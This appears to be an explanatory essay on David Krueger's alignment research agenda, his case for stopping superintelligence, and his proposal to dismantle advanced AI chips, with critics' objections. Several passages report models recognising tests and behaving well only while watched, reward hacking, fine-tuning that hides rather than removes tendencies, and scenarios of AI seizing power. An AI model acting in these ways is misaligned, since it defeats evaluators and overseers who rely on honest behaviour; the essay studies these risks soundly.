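By 2024 the group had shifted its attention to language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly big enough for a dissertation. Anwar led the work, and Krueger was the senior adviser among more than 40 authors. Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding of the models, such as how they reason and what they can do. Six concern the methods for building and deploying them, and five concern society, including misuse, jobs and weak governance.

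The agenda treats alignment and safety separately, because an aligned model could still be dangerous if its developer had bad intentions. It deliberately favours problems that are not speculative, and it should not be read as an argument that AI will cause extinction. It also cannot establish how serious the dangers are. Engineers have often run useful machines safely before anyone fully understood them, and the agenda does not show which of its many open questions, if any, would lead to disaster if left unanswered.

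One of the 18 challenges is that fine-tuning does not reliably assure alignment. A model first learns to imitate a vast body of text, good and bad, and developers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Anwar and colleagues warned that this second stage can generalize in unpredictable ways, as the insecure-code experiment later confirmed. It may also teach a model to avoid the outputs that testers penalize while leaving the underlying tendency in place. And developers cannot deliberately remove a dangerous ability they do not know about. However, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, an August 2025 paper listed in the bibliography *David Krueger*, found that better training settings prevented much of the loss of safety that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself.

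Another challenge is that tests of language models are confounded and biased. A small change in wording can change a model's score. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score reflects memory. Human graders make mistakes, and a second model used as a grader has its own biases. Supervision is even harder when a system produces work that its graders cannot check. The worry that a system might recognise a test and behave well only until it ends became more pressing in 2025, when Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not yet as reliably as people could.

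## David Krueger's case for stopping the race to superintelligence

David Krueger wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at almost every task. At Cambridge he studied how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goal, but he doubted that research alone would solve the problem. He now campaigns to convince the public that research alone won't solve it.

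### From research to campaigning

Before Krueger worried about AI, he was more concerned with why people so often fail to act together. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, which draws on interviews from April and June 2026, he told Henri Mattila that he once thought AI was centuries away.

In 2012 Krueger came across Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning and realized that superintelligence might arrive within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping the experts would have good reasons not to worry. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had found hardly anyone thinking about the risk, and that researchers feared that mentioning it would hurt their careers.

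While at Cambridge, Krueger wrote on his Future of Life Institute profile page that technical research may matter but is "unlikely to play a decisive" role. He saw the arrival of advanced AI as a problem of global coordination. He still listed several technical projects and thought reward models were among the most promising short-term approaches to alignment.

In spring 2023 the White House press secretary laughed when asked whether it was crazy to fear that AI would kill everyone. Krueger (2023) replied in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, that it was not crazy, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. He also initiated the 2023 extinction statement, which calls for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

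Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety also lists Krueger and Samuel Albanie, then an assistant professor of engineering at Cambridge. Ghahramani, Rasmussen and Weller do not appear on the October 2024 list, but it may have been incomplete because it ended with a button for showing more names. The statement prescribes no policy, which helps explain why both Krueger and the chief executives he now wants to stop could sign it.

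By November 2023 he was a research director at the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. In an interview for the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), he called for better ways of evaluating AI systems and for governments to take part, because developers mostly "mark their own homework". He already had doubts about evaluations, because a new style of prompt might bring out a dangerous ability that the tests had missed, and it might be impossible to predict how a system would behave once users had retrained it or connected it to other tools.

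Krueger left the institute in early 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila that the job had kept him from continuing his public outreach, and that the institute's technical research and safety testing were inadequate to the risk and gave false assurance. Geoffrey Irving, who also signed the extinction statement and later became a research director at the institute, calls it a favourite job in *Reflections on AISI*. He credits the institute with sharpening discussion of AI risk inside the British and other governments, but Krueger wanted governments to act as well.

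In November 2025 Krueger announced that his new nonprofit, Evitable (meaning "not inevitable"), was hiring. Evitable said in an appeal for donations that it planned to spend 2026 getting its message into the news, building coalitions and making AI a prominent issue before the US midterm elections, which it hoped would serve as a referendum on developing more advanced AI. At that point it had about $40,000 in tentative promises from private donors. It acknowledged that the campaign could backfire, for instance by making AI risk a partisan issue.

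### Why he expects to lose control of superintelligence

Krueger's argument starts from AI companies' stated goal of building systems that can do anything a person can, including physical work through robots, and do it better, faster and more cheaply. But the behaviour of such systems emerges from training rather than being designed piece by piece, and he told the Canadian committee that thousands of research papers had not explained how they work.

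He also argued that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. For ordinary products, a long run of successful tests is evidence of reliability. If a part survives 3,000 independent trials, an engineer can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. But that calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an AI system that detects a test may behave differently in it. Krueger told Mattila that this had happened with a recent Anthropic model. He said the company could not evaluate the model properly and was fairly sure that the model could detect when it was being tested. Superintelligence would be even harder to test, because giving a system a realistic chance to seize power would itself be dangerous.

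Companies therefore rely on giving their systems the right goals, which they can do only approximately. Krueger fears that a small error could lead a superintelligence to take resources that people need to survive. His group's theorem on reward hacking lends this fear some support, but it shows only that small errors can matter, not that they usually will.

Researchers have worked for over a decade on alignment, safety testing and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs). Krueger told Mattila that even with an unlimited budget, they have no plan that they could complete in a known amount of time. He thinks the problems might take decades to solve, or might be practically unsolvable for the kind of AI that companies now build.

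### Losing power without a rebellion

Krueger thinks competition would push people to hand their decisions to AI, so they could lose control even if alignment goes better than he expects and no system ever turns against its developers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) sets out how this could happen. Krueger wrote it with Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud (a former student of Rasmussen) and others. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also published the argument as a position paper at a leading machine learning conference. The argument starts from the observation that companies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need workers and taxpayers, who can therefore bargain. Once AI does the work better, institutions can pursue profit or national security without keeping people satisfied.

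An invented example shows how power could shift without anyone seizing it. Two groups of companies start with equal wealth. One lets AI make its decisions and grows by 8% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 3%. Both get richer, but after 30 years the first group has about four-fifths of the combined wealth, and after 50 years more than nine-tenths. Its human owners are rich on paper, but they got rich by leaving the decisions to AI, and Krueger expects AI to decide how to spend the money too.

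On a podcast hosted by Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud drew a comparison with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth that industrialization created. The comparison shows that an elite can see its position weakening and still fail to stop the decline. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, and their families survived, so the comparison is a better guide to disempowerment than to extinction.

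In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 blog post, Krueger argues that people will use a powerful enough AI tool even if they distrust it. He is responding to the claim that the market will make AI safe because customers will insist on AI they can trust. His example is a button that pays $1 million per press but has a 1% chance of destroying the world each time. Whoever presses it gets all the money, but everyone shares the risk. After 69 presses, the chance that the world has survived is about 50%.

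The shift may begin before AI works independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more efficient, they could outcompete other workers even if their work reflects human values less well, and more of the economy and culture would then drift away from what people want.

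Krueger thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that the same competition drives both gradual disempowerment and AI seizing power. Companies would hand over decisions to AI and ignore warning signs until one of their experiments produced a system that rebelled.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from dying out, since people could remain numerous and prosperous after permanently losing their say. Its definition of permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way to regain influence, and depending on AI does not necessarily lead to that. Krueger links disempowerment to extinction by arguing that companies and governments pursuing their own goals through AI would probably destroy things that people need to live. He described to Mattila an economy of successful companies in which AI does all the producing and consuming and no humans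 are left. That outcome is possible, but the case for it is weaker than the case for lost influence.

Critics have found other gaps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including this one, assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But mass unemployment might provoke a political revolt that interrupts that progress. In an online discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commenter argued that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it, would solve the problem. People could then take back the decisions they had handed to AI. If Krueger is right about competition, though, they would seldom dare to, because whoever did so first would fall behind.

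### How likely, and how soon

In January 2026, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass people across the board in roughly five years unless the world changed course, and that extinction "could be more likely than not". He also gave the Canadian committee an estimate of about five years. In the interviews that spring and summer, he said the end of humanity was more likely than not on the current trajectory. He thought superhuman AI would probably arrive within four years, and he expected superhuman robots no more than four years after that.

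These estimates assume that nothing is done, and Krueger told Mattila that things might still turn out well or even very well. He has not shown how he arrives at "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. His argument gives reasons to take extinction seriously but does not establish that it is more likely than survival. He does not think the case for stopping depends on that, because even a much smaller chance of extinction would make it reckless to go on.

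### Removing the chips

Krueger proposes an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He explains the plan most fully in an April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*. The plan takes advantage of the small number of suppliers. TSMC, in Taiwan, leads in making the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind and China's best manufacturer further back. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the ones used for advanced chips, and it gets its lenses from Zeiss in Germany. Most finished AI chips go into data centres, which are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling.

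Governments could compensate the companies they closed and offer generous prices for any chips unaccounted for. Countries would need ways to check on one another, and might have to monitor former chip engineers in case they secretly resumed chipmaking. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join. He sees the United States as the main obstacle because it is ahead and racing hardest.

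He prefers this to a pause by one country, which would last only until its rivals caught up. If the United States stopped alone, it might gain a few months or years. That would probably not be enough time, since researchers do not even know all the questions they need to answer.

He also prefers it to letting AI spread and policing its use. Mattila asked whether governments could simply require a person to approve important decisions. Krueger replied that a freely available version of any leading system tends to appear within about a year, and people could run it on their own computers. Enforcing the rule, he argued, would mean watching what everyone does with any computer. That surveillance would concentrate power dangerously and probably fail anyway, while inspecting factories and data centres would be far less intrusive.

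Delay makes the plan less effective because more chips go into circulation and knowledge of how to make them spreads. AI models also become more powerful, so the few chips that inspectors miss matter more. Krueger fears that governments would then turn to mass surveillance or, after a disaster, start bombing data centres. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, by another writer, objects that decisions about new factories will have little effect before 2028, which is too late if AI advances very fast. Krueger's plan partly avoids this objection because it would also remove existing chips, but his own forecast leaves only a few years to negotiate the treaty.

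*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances but keep today's safe AI applications. Krueger's plan would end many of those applications too, because they run on the same chips.

American politics has moved somewhat toward his position. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, according to the newsletter *AI 185: Preference Cascade*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that some 1,337 people, including senior staff at the main Western AI companies, had asked the US government in a statement to help pace AI progress, which is much less drastic than dismantling the hardware.

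### Objections to the plan

Mattila worried mainly that controls on AI would give governments great authority over information and private business, and might conflict with the American right to free speech. Mattila thought that anyone proposing such powers must first show that catastrophe is plausible. Krueger answers that he chose to target chips to avoid a surveillance state, and that waiting would make harsher measures more tempting. This addresses surveillance of ordinary people, but governments would still be closing some of the world's most valuable companies, a drawback he accepts.

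It is also unclear how much chip production Krueger would stop. He says that people would keep their phones and laptops, but TSMC makes chips for those too. A reader of his blog asked whether he meant to close the company entirely, and his post does not answer the question. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by a different writer, describes a plan that would leave existing devices alone. At current growth rates, the total computing power of consumer hardware would not double until the mid-2030s. At that point, regulators could cap production or require new designs that cannot be used to train AI.

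Krueger has not explained what should happen if a major country refuses to join or is caught cheating. It is also unclear how the ban would end. He wants to use the time to answer the technical and social questions properly, but he thinks some of the technical ones may have no answer for the current kind of AI. In that case the ban might have to be permanent, or last until researchers found a different way to build AI.

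### Would AI reach everyone?

Mattila also asked how extinction would happen, since billions of people live with little advanced technology and it is hard to see how AI would take charge of a remote village. Krueger conceded that nobody knows the details. He asked Mattila to imagine robots that mine the materials, run the factories and design better robots, with no human labour to slow them down. If they also ran the government and the security forces, people could not easily switch them off. The robots might never set out to kill anyone, but their computing infrastructure could heat the planet until nobody could live on it, even in a remote village.

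A rough calculation shows how much this depends on speed. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. To release a tenth as much heat as the sunlight provides, robots would have to use about 600 times as much power as humanity does today, and get it from a source other than the sun. Reaching that level would take more than two centuries if energy use grew 3% a year, but less than ten years if robot industry doubled its use every year. Krueger's scenario needs growth close to the faster rate, and he supports it by arguing that human labour is the main limit on production.

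Mattila replied that people are very good at resisting technology, even when it would help them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan developed a more general version of this point in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organizations change. They would focus on reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

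Krueger replied to Mattila that whoever refuses to use AI will lose power to those who use it. This is persuasive for companies with fierce competitors, but less so for courts, hospitals and ministries, which can stay slow for decades without going out of business. He has not shown how quickly competition would overcome that resistance. If it took 30 years, governments would have time to try much milder measures first.

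### Would the warning signs come early enough?

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed the extinction statement, but he does not expect catastrophe by default. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that the arguments for catastrophic misalignment make it plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but not likely. Developers were then using rewards to train models on tasks that lasted a week at most, which he thought would more naturally teach a model to grab rewards quickly than to pursue an ambitious plan over many years. Most of the reported cases of models lying or scheming did not, on closer inspection, resemble a capable system with an ambitious goal of its own.

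Shah also expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly relative to computing power and labour, so researchers should see many problems coming and be able to work on them in weaker systems. He accepts that some risk remains when AI first becomes able to take over, because behaviour it learned earlier might not hold then, and that a model's tendency to misbehave can change substantially from one version to the next.

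Krueger's general reply is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Progress has repeatedly surprised researchers, AI could speed up its own development, and a system much smarter than its makers might do harm in a way they had not thought to look for. By the time the warning signs were clear, companies might be too rich and society too dependent on AI to stop. This is a good argument against relying on early warnings, but Krueger has not answered Shah's more specific point about what current training is likely to teach AI systems, which bears directly on Krueger's estimate that extinction is more likely than survival.

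Shah's objection applies less to gradual disempowerment, which does not require a model with secret long-term goals. Shah fears that governance will fall behind if AI speeds up research, because people who work on governance may be less able or willing to use AI to speed up their own work. He would respond by helping governance move faster, while Krueger would rather stop the technology until governance has caught up.
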